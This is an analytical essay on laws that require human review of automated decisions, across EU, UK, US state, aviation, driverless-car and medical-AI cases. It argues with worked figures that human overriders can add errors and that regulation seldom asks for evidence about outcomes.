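For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. To illustrate the effect, suppose the software proposes 100 matches, of which 80 are right, and each checker confirms 90% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones.

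| Who must confirm the match | Right matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| One person | 72 | 4 | 12 |
| Two people | 65 | 1 | 16 |

The second checker prevents about three wrong identifications but blocks about seven right ones, so total errors increase. The check is still worthwhile if a wrong identification is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed one, which seems plausible when the police might arrest the wrong person. These figures also depend on the checkers erring independently. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, in which case the second prevents fewer wrong identifications than the table shows.

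The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This exception doesn't require anyone to show that one checker, or none, would do better.

None of these duties applies yet. A separate law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, mainly because the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities were not ready in time. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Organizations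 originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The delay leaves time to develop better tests. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should meet the oversight requirement. The missing standards could require developers to test the system with the kind of people who would oversee it in practice and report the combined accuracy of system and overseer, or they could equally require only a list of training courses.

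### Britain's undefined "meaningful"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which reverse the old presumption against fully automated decisions. An organization may now make most significant decisions without a person, provided it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

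Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Article doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behavior. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A minister could in principle use that power to require evidence about results, but Article 22D doesn't require them to.

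In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on their view. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

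Britain has made it easier to automate a decision entirely, but not because anyone has shown that the software does better alone. A company with a poor algorithm gets the same permission as one with an excellent one, as long as both provide the required safeguards and comply with the rest of data protection law.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, healthcare, education or public benefits. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law applies only where the software's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

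This gives employers a reason to say that a manager made the decision and the score hardly mattered. The state attorney general's rules, adopted in November, make that harder. As explained by Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, they presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager

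- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the subject expertise to conduct the review;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores is still subject to the presumption, but can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

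An employer that fails to rebut the presumption hasn't broken the law, but it must then give applicants notice, explain the software's role to anyone it rejects and offer "meaningful human review" on request. Under the statute, the reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, access to the primary evidence and enough information about how the software works. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". Under the rules, the employer has 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist in it.

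Under the statute, an employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the Act's list of definitions doesn't include. An employer could try to argue that a review that adds errors is not commercially reasonable, but the wording more naturally refers to cost and practicality.

The law's practical effect is uncertain. According to Staney, the attorney general's rules were not yet final in early December. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce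 that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and that businesses can't plan around it.

### Corroboration and an exception in California

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the output with supporting information. SmarterArticles, drawing on law firms' summaries, lists managerial evaluations, personnel records, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Penalties run to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue.

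Requiring evidence is better than requiring an override button. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, while the company said that supervisors could override the system. Both statements could be true if supervisors seldom did so.

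However, the evidence can be less independent than it looks. Suppose software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner has recorded too much idle time. The reviewer finds three warnings about idle time in her personnel file. If the same software issued those warnings using data from the same scanner, they do not corroborate the recommendation. Treating them as further evidence is called correlation neglect. Interviewing her might reveal that the scanner was broken, which the software could not detect.

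Most American laws are less demanding. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) describes a Virginia law that requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and bills under which any human review of a healthcare document would remove the duty to disclose that AI was used. It warns that a cursory review can then be enough to escape the requirements. Other bills protect the reviewer's freedom to disagree. One California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override AI, and an earlier version would have banned performance measures that might pressure them to accept the AI's recommendations.

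An exception in California's privacy rules comes closest to a test of results. The rules apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. These businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business is exempt from this requirement if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform in a job or course, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

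Here, at last, a person's role depends partly on how well the software performs. But "works" is a vague standard. Software that chooses slightly better than chance arguably works, even if a manager would choose much better. The rule also makes no comparison between the software alone and the software with a reviewer. And it only removes the duty to offer a person, so a business that has a harmful reviewer may keep one. (Some regulators have gone further and taken the person out.)

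### How independence affects accuracy

Under these laws, the ideal reviewer forms their own view and is willing to act on it. Replacing a reviewer who approves everything with one like this will lead to more overrides. Whether decisions improve depends on how often the new reviewer is right when they disagree with the software.

Let d be the share of cases in which the reviewer, left alone, would disagree with the software. Let r be the share of those disagreements in which the reviewer is right, and k the share in which the reviewer sticks to their own view, which is a rough measure of independence. If the reviewer is equally firm when right and when wrong, the change in accuracy compared with the software alone is

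**d × k × (2r − 1)**

The last term is positive if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements and negative if they are right in fewer than half. Greater independence increases the size of the term without changing its sign. The table shows the result for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with 100 disagreements.

| How often the reviewer sticks to their own view | Change in correct decisions if right in 60 of the 100 | Change in correct decisions if right in 40 of the 100 |
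|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | +4 | −4 |
| 80% of the time | +16 | −16 |
| Always | +20 | −20 |

An inspector who measured only independence would rate the bottom row best in both columns. A law that turned rubber stamps into independent reviewers would help in the first column but cause errors in the second, where rubber-stamping is nearly harmless.

Real reviewers usually hold to their own view somewhat more firmly when they are right, so some deference to the system can help them. On the knee scans, the radiologists' overrides led to a net loss of 36 correct readings. If they had kept their own view in every disagreement, the net loss would have been 61.

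Ignoring the software would have lowered the doctors' accuracy in all seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues collected. Always following it would have raised accuracy in four and lowered it in three, by their scoring.

The reviewer's disagreement with the software is therefore the most awkward evidence that Colorado accepts. It is quite good evidence that the manager didn't simply accept the software's score. But a harmful override counts just as much as a right one, and an employer could produce the evidence by encouraging managers to depart from the score occasionally. Hennis similarly suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that they can. Suppose software is right in 98 of every 100 decisions. A perfect reviewer would override it twice. If a reviewer overrode it five times to look independent, at least three of those overrides would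 be wrong. This pressure to override would do more harm as the software improved.

In August, the attorney general's office also considered a draft standard that would have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the manager recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, according to Ogletree Deakins. Experiments have had mixed results on whether deciding first makes people more accurate, but the record would be useful either way because an employer could compare it with the final decisions and with how the people it hired performed. The employer still wouldn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed.

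The laws also tend to blur the difference between forming a view without relying on the software's output and having information the software didn't use. A manager who reads an applicant's résumé without looking at the score does the first. But if the software has already scored the same résumé, the manager has no new evidence, and adding a person helps least in this case in Amin and colleagues' model. Interviewing the applicant could provide information the software lacks. Colorado's requirement to review "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's term for the software) covers both the résumé and the interview. A rule aimed at accuracy would favor information the software had not used.

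Time and authority are more likely to improve decisions, because a reviewer can't catch an error without them. But they also let a reviewer introduce errors, so their presence doesn't show that oversight is useful, even though useful oversight requires them. Even formal authority may not be enough. McClune argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems themselves penalize that person. In McClune's example, the model determines which corrections from a user count as normal, and the user can only start over. Removing such obstacles would improve decisions if they mainly discourage correct overrides, but would make decisions worse if they mainly discourage harmful ones, even if removing them were fairer to the reviewer.

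### Rights as well as accuracy

Defenders of these laws can answer that a right to human involvement exists for reasons other than quality control. Crick points out that the people affected by a decision matter as well as the operator. Someone refused a job or a benefit needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge it and have an effective way to do so. On this view, Uber wronged a driver if it cut off their income with nobody to hear their side, even if the driver had committed fraud. Labor advocates also regard a guaranteed human role as protection for workers whose jobs software might replace.

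The argument is convincing as a defense of notice, reasons and a hearing. It is a weaker defense of requiring someone to review every decision, because a claimant can have all three if the software decides and a person hears appeals. It is weakest for Article 14 of the AI Act, where the stated aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If an overseer causes more missed diagnoses than they prevent, the oversight has failed to meet that aim.

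Much also depends on which way the reviewer can change the result. Under SB 947, the reviewer can stop a dismissal the software recommends but has no role in dismissing a worker the software would keep. Colorado provides review on request only after a bad outcome for the applicant. The SSRC mentions a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, but apparently not decisions to pay. In each case, a mistaken reviewer is unlikely to leave the person under review worse off than the software would have.

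Suppose software recommends dismissing 100 workers, and a reviewer blocks 30 of the dismissals. Under the employer's own rules, 18 of those 30 workers deserved dismissal and 12 did not, so the reviewer has prevented 12 errors but added 18, a net increase of six. Anyone who thinks wrongly dismissing a worker is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly keeping one should still want the reviewer to stay. The appeal to rights is therefore partly a claim about how much each error matters, and the override count helps to show whether the difference is large enough to justify keeping the reviewer. Some defenders of that appeal would refuse to weigh a right against other harms, and no count could settle the matter for them.

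The same defense is harder to make for a manager who sees every applicant's score. That manager can reject someone the software would have chosen, and that person has an equal right to a fair decision. Even a review open only to rejected applicants can have this effect when there is just one job, because giving it to the person who complained means taking it from someone who had no reason to complain.

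## Where have regulators taken the person out, and on what showing?

Most of the laws described so far would keep a genuine reviewer even if that person made the software's decisions worse. In a few fields, however, regulators have let a machine act without a person or have told people to obey it. The questions in each case are what evidence, if any, supported the rule, which humans the machine was compared with, which situations the rule covers, and what would bring the person back.

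### Autopilot at high altitude

Jets flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically because altimeters are less accurate in thin air. Europe halved that gap in 2002, and the United States in 2005, for aircraft with accurate enough instruments and an autopilot that holds the assigned altitude. Lobel cites this change, known as reduced vertical separation, as proof that aviation has long had "humans-out-of-the-loop rules".

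The evidence for the change was strong. Planners set a ceiling of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from lost vertical separation, measured how closely real aircraft held their altitudes, and calculated the risk of collision from that. But the ceiling was a fixed standard, so nobody had to show that pilots flying by hand would do worse. They probably would, since holding an altitude for hours takes constant small corrections.

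The rule also leaves pilots more control than Lobel suggests. They stay at the controls, watch the instruments and can take over, so they are on the loop. Official guidance lets them switch off the autopilot in some situations, including turbulence, although Lobel describes autopilot as the standard for harsh weather. If the autopilot or an altimeter fails, the crew tells the controller, who restores the 2,000-foot gap.

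### Obeying the device over the controller

Aviation has a better example of a rule against human overrides. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The devices on two approaching aircraft coordinate, so one crew climbs while the other descends.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo jet's system instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

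International guidance at the time was unclear about whether pilots should follow the device or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization required pilots to follow the device even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report the device's instruction, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

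The Überlingen collision and a 2001 near miss between two Japanese airliners prompted the change. In both, one crew followed a controller over the device. Two incidents can't replace a count of overrides, because they don't show how often controllers had been right. The better argument for the rule is that each device relies on the other crew obeying theirs. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if the cargo jet had stayed level. It was fatal because the cargo crew was obeying its device, which relied on the Russian crew doing the same.

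An override that is reasonable by itself can therefore do harm when somebody else is relying on the machine's answer. Choosing better controllers would not solve this, because even an excellent controller can't see which instructions the devices are about to give. The argument hardly applies to a radiologist, because overriding the software on one scan doesn't make its reading of the next one dangerous.

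### Driverless vehicles in California

California let companies remove the driver before most of the evidence existed. Since 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has been able to permit cars with nobody at the wheel. To offer rides to the public, the manufacturer must certify that it has concluded from its own tests that the cars are safe, and must maintain a link to a remote operator. The 2018 rules did not require the cars to have a lower crash rate than human drivers.

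California's rules allowed the DMV to bring the driver back. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver.

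The best evidence came later, from Waymo, whose taxis have no driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag went off were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Serious injuries were also significantly less frequent across all crashes, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

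An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers, 68% fewer according to TechSpot. The exception was Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had a slightly higher crash rate over a small number of miles. TechSpot also notes that companies must report their crashes but not how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. If a competitor did not, a regulator could not calculate its crash rate per mile.

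Deaths are harder to compare. According to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. That is too few to show reliably whether Waymo's rate is lower.

These results are good evidence for replacing human taxi drivers in the cities where Waymo operates, but they have little bearing on the two bills that would have required a human operator in driverless trucks. Trucks are heavier, take longer to stop and spend more time on highways. Evaluating the bills also requires comparing a truck driving itself with the same truck with an operator who can take over, whereas Waymo's study compares software with people who drive unaided.

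Governor Newsom's vetoes of those bills do not fill the gap. Lobel says that Newsom, in his 2023 veto, cited evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety and that an operator's override could reduce it. But in his veto message, Newsom mainly argued that the bill was unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks. In the part of the 2024 message that Lobel quotes, Newsom writes about protecting workers, encouraging innovation, and the legislature's rejection of amendments.

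Driverless heavy trucks stayed off the road even after the vetoes, because the DMV's rules excluded autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. As first proposed in April 2025, the DMV's new rules would let manufacturers test these trucks with a safety driver, then without one, and finally use them commercially. A manufacturer would have to complete 500,000 test miles at each testing stage. This would produce some evidence before the safety driver is removed, but a mileage requirement alone doesn't set an acceptable crash rate.

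### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

In arguing for driverless cars, Lobel cites a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration figure that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. The figure comes from a survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each one, usually the last failure before the crash, and in 94% of cases they assigned it to a driver. The agency warns in its summary that the critical reason is not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

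If a driver misses a stop sign behind an overgrown tree and crashes, the crash would count toward the 94%, although trimming the tree might have prevented it. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, objected that the figure relieves everyone else of responsibility, including the people who design roads and vehicles.

The 94% also leaves out the errors that software would make. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 94 of them through driver error. Software that avoided all 94 but caused 110 of its own would leave 116 crashes. In 2020, IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate that better perception and freedom from drink, drugs and fatigue would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent many of the others, developers would have to program the software to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's crash rates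 support Lobel's position much better than the 94% does, because they include the software's mistakes.

### An eye test without a doctor's reading

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which screens for this damage and was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in a year.

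In a trial published in 2018, Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, tested it with colleagues on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Specialist readers used more detailed images than the device received to determine who had the disease.

| Measure | Goal set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the device detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
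| Patients without it whom the device cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The device returned a result for about 96% of the patients whose eye photographs were good enough for the specialists to grade. It met both goals, although the interval for its detection rate extends below 85%, so the true rate could be slightly under the goal.

The specialists supplied the correct answers, so the trial had no ordinary eye doctor as a human baseline. It also had no group in which a doctor could overrule the device. It therefore showed that the device was good enough to use alone, but not that a doctor would have made its results worse. Many patients skip their yearly eye exam, so for them a doctor is not the realistic alternative to the device.

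Eye doctors examine only the patients the device refers, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the trial's rates, the device refers 174 of them and misses 26, and also refers 74 healthy patients. Eye doctors see 248 people instead of 1,000, but nobody checks the 26 missed patients until their next test. That is reasonable for a disease that usually develops slowly, but it would be bad for the children with stomach pain, who may need treatment within hours. The authorization excludes patients who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a doctor whatever the software finds.

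### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state waived its own requirements for the company Doctronic, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

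The parties signed the terms in October 2025, although the published document is still called a draft. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors leave in stages:

1. a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy;
2. doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterward;
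3. doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the second stage. The change is sensible because reviewing 250 allergy prescriptions shows very little about blood thinners.

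Early results were mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

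The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor didn't review every case. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the second doctor looked only at the nine that the first had questioned, and accepted about six of them. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 91 that the first approved. A fair test would have both doctors judge a random sample of all the cases, without seeing the AI's answers or each other's.

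A doctor's agreement does not show that the AI was right. The agreement with Doctronic tracks how often doctors agree with its AI but sets no minimum rate. In a second pilot, with the company Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen well short. But according to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, another doctor might have failed Legion's test too. Reviewers who approve everything without thinking would also help the AI pass, so automation bias could lead to their removal.

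Even perfect agreement would not rule out rare disasters. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 divided by 250). After 1,250 clean cases, it could still be as high as 0.24%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the human baseline for prescription renewals but doesn't measure it. It points out that busy clinics often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that most states let pharmacists issue some emergency refills based only on what they have dispensed before. This is a fair reply to critics who compare the AI with an ideal doctor who reads the full medical record. But the memorandum concedes that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that a full record matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. It recommended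 encouraging patients to share their records without requiring it.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it is not evidence for moving to the next one. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that robust evidence of benefits was not yet available. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so those results do not show what happens when no doctor reviews a renewal first.

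Utah has several ways to bring a person back into the decision. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, pharmacists can refer a renewal to one, and the AI must do so when it finds conflicting information or a complex case. The state can end the pilot at any time, and has already removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It has also kept a doctor's name on every prescription, even those no doctor has read. The agreement protects doctors from state discipline if they only lend their name, but patients can still sue the company. The memorandum required Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said it could not be liable for malpractice.

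Another pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further and lets AI issue first prescriptions, for mild acne. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, then makes daily checks of the next 500 patients' prescriptions after the AI has issued them, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Starting a treatment is usually riskier than renewing one, yet Nolla needs fewer advance reviews than Doctronic. The state can defend this because the AI may choose only from approved creams and similar treatments, which are unlikely to do lasting harm.

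### What welfare, hiring and sentencing lack

Of these cases, only the collision-avoidance rule rests on evidence that people had made things worse by overriding the machine. In the others, regulators accepted evidence that the machine met a fixed standard, that its maker was satisfied with it, or that doctors usually agreed with it. They could accept weaker evidence about the person partly because most of the tasks were narrow, the errors were countable, and there was a safe fallback if the machine failed. Other public decisions vary widely in these respects.

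| Decision | What counts as an error | Who can find the errors | What happens if the machine can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | A crash | Police, insurers and the company | The car stops and remote staff help |
| Screening eyes | A missed case or a false alarm | Specialists with better images | An eye doctor examines the patient |
| Paying a benefit | A result that the facts and rules don't support | A panel that rechecks the file | An official decides |
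| Hiring | Rejecting someone who would have done the job better | Nobody, for most rejected applicants | A manager decides, but the job may go to someone else first |
| Sentencing | No agreed definition | Nobody | A judge decides |

Welfare comes closest to the cases in which regulators have removed the person, at least where a claim depends only on facts such as income and household size. Claims that depend on hardship or fitness to work are harder, because two careful officials may disagree about them. An agency could automate the income test and leave these judgments to people, just as Utah excluded the drugs that need regular laboratory tests.

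Hiring has no countable outcome, because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, and a supervisor's ratings of those hired may also be biased. A wrong rejection also can't be corrected later, the way next year's eye test can catch a missed case, because someone else will have the job by then.

Sentencing has no agreed goal. A court may want to punish, deter, protect the public or help someone reform, and a prediction of reoffending bears on only some of these. An appeal can correct a sentence, but sometimes only after the defendant has served much of it. Some narrower tasks in criminal justice are much better suited to automation. Lobel cites a proposal by Colleen Chien for the state to clear old criminal records automatically instead of waiting for each person to apply. If the law defines eligibility by the type of offense and the time since conviction, software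 can check both, and an auditor can count the mistakes.

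## Why is the line hard to write into a rule, and what has been proposed?

Suppose a legislature starts with welfare and tries to write a law that says when officials may overrule the software that assesses claims. A hypothetical example shows what the law would have to settle. An agency pays a heating benefit and receives 10,000 claims a month. About 8,000 are routine and depend only on wages and household size. The other 2,000 are irregular because somebody has to judge what counts as income, for example when the claimant is self-employed or has just separated from a partner. A panel has rechecked enough files to estimate how many decisions are wrong each month.

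| Who decides | Errors, 8,000 routine claims | Errors, 2,000 irregular claims | Errors, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Software alone | 160 | 300 | 460 |
| Software, with officials who can override it | 250 | 230 | 480 |

Officials make 40 correct overrides on routine claims and 200 on irregular ones, along with 130 harmful overrides on each type. For simplicity, every error counts equally.

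### Which official, and by what margin?

The last row describes an average official who spends five minutes on each claim. Suppose senior specialists with 20 minutes per claim would reduce the total to 380 errors, while officials in an overloaded office with two minutes per claim would raise it to 540. The software alone makes 460. A law that compares the software with "a human reviewer" could therefore keep or remove the reviewer, depending on which kind of reviewer the drafters had in mind.

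Lobel would compare an automated system with the people actually available to make the decision, because experts are scarce. Lobel also notes that experiments can overstate how well people perform. Early studies that compared people with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, gave participants running feedback on their accuracy. The feedback helped them do better, but they still only roughly matched the program.

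This is the right baseline for a patient or claimant who needs a decision now. As a legal test, though, it lets an agency prove that its reviewers are useless by giving them too little time. The 540 errors in the overloaded office are partly the fault of whoever set the two-minute limit. A law could address this by requiring the agency to report how long reviewers get and what it would take to do better. Here, specialists would need about 3,300 hours a month to make 80 fewer errors than the software alone, or 42 hours per error. An agency could reasonably decide not to spend that much time, but it should have to disclose that decision.

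The law must also specify how large a drop in errors would justify removing officials. Removing them from routine claims would cut errors from 250 to 160 a month, or by 36%. That would be enough if the law required only "fewer errors", but if it required half as many, the officials would stay and the agency would make 90 more mistakes a month than it would without them.

If the margin were zero, differences due to chance would often trigger the law. Over all 10,000 claims, officials make 240 right overrides and 260 harmful ones. If every override were a coin toss, a gap at least that wide would appear more than a third of the time. Some margin is also sensible if the change would be hard to undo. But Lobel is right that regulators tend to count the risks of using software and ignore the risks of leaving it unused, which can make a very demanding margin seem to have no downside.

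### Which claims?

Opposing sides could each quote the same audit correctly by choosing which claims the law covers. Someone who wants to remove the officials could write the law for "benefit claims", where there were 480 errors with officials and 460 without. The officials' union could write it for "claims involving irregular income", where there were 230 errors with officials and 300 without.

Smaller classes give each side more results to choose from. Suppose officials made no difference to accuracy, and someone divided the claims into 20 groups and tested each at the usual 5% level. The chance of finding at least one group in which officials seemed to help or harm would be about 64%. The law should therefore make the agency register its classes before anyone sees the results. Each class must also be defined by something the agency knows when a claim arrives. Human review would ideally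 cover the claims that the software gets wrong, but nobody can identify those claims in advance.

### How long does a finding last?

Officials add about 11 errors per 1,000 routine claims and remove 35 per 1,000 irregular ones, so they reduce errors overall only when irregular claims exceed about 24% of the total. If a local factory closed and its workers became self-employed, that share might rise from 20% to 25%. Officials would then go from adding errors overall to removing them, although neither they nor the software had changed.

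A software update could have the opposite effect. Suppose a new version made 150 errors on irregular claims instead of 300. If officials still caught two thirds of the errors and still made 130 harmful overrides, they would add a net 30 errors, compared with a net reduction of 70 before the update.

Examples of failure also go out of date. Lobel notes that people often cite Amazon's experimental hiring software, which learned to disfavor women, as proof that such software is biased. They seldom add that Amazon tested it for bias and never put it into use.

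A rule could make each finding expire after a fixed period or after a major change in the software, the claims or the staff, but it would have to define "major". If the supplier updates the software every month and the test needs several months of claims, a finding that expired with every update would always be out of date.

### Can the reviewers come back?

If the software gets worse, an agency that has removed its officials may want them back, but by then they may have lost the skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, people who must repeatedly approve an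 agent's steps stop paying close attention to them, and experienced programmers come to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

Similarly, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later made errors, people had become worse at noticing even obvious ones.

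Both findings are about people who were still using or supervising the system. Officials kept in the loop as a precaution may therefore keep their jobs but lose the ability to take over. Suppose that after three years of approving the software's decisions, officials working alone would make 1,200 errors a month instead of 800. If a fault then raised the software's errors to 1,000 a month, switching it off would increase errors, although doing so at the start would have reduced them.

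Officials need practice at deciding claims themselves. The agency could give them 300 randomly chosen claims a month without showing them the software's answers. At their original error rates, this would cause about ten more errors a month than letting the software decide those claims. Their results would also show whether they were getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures, including rotating staff and preserving their knowledge of the field.

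### Who gains from the answer?

At five minutes per claim, human review takes the agency about 830 hours a month. If a test showed that the officials were useless, managers would save that time, but the officials could lose their jobs. Professional bodies share the officials' interest in keeping people involved. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that doctors will still have a role.

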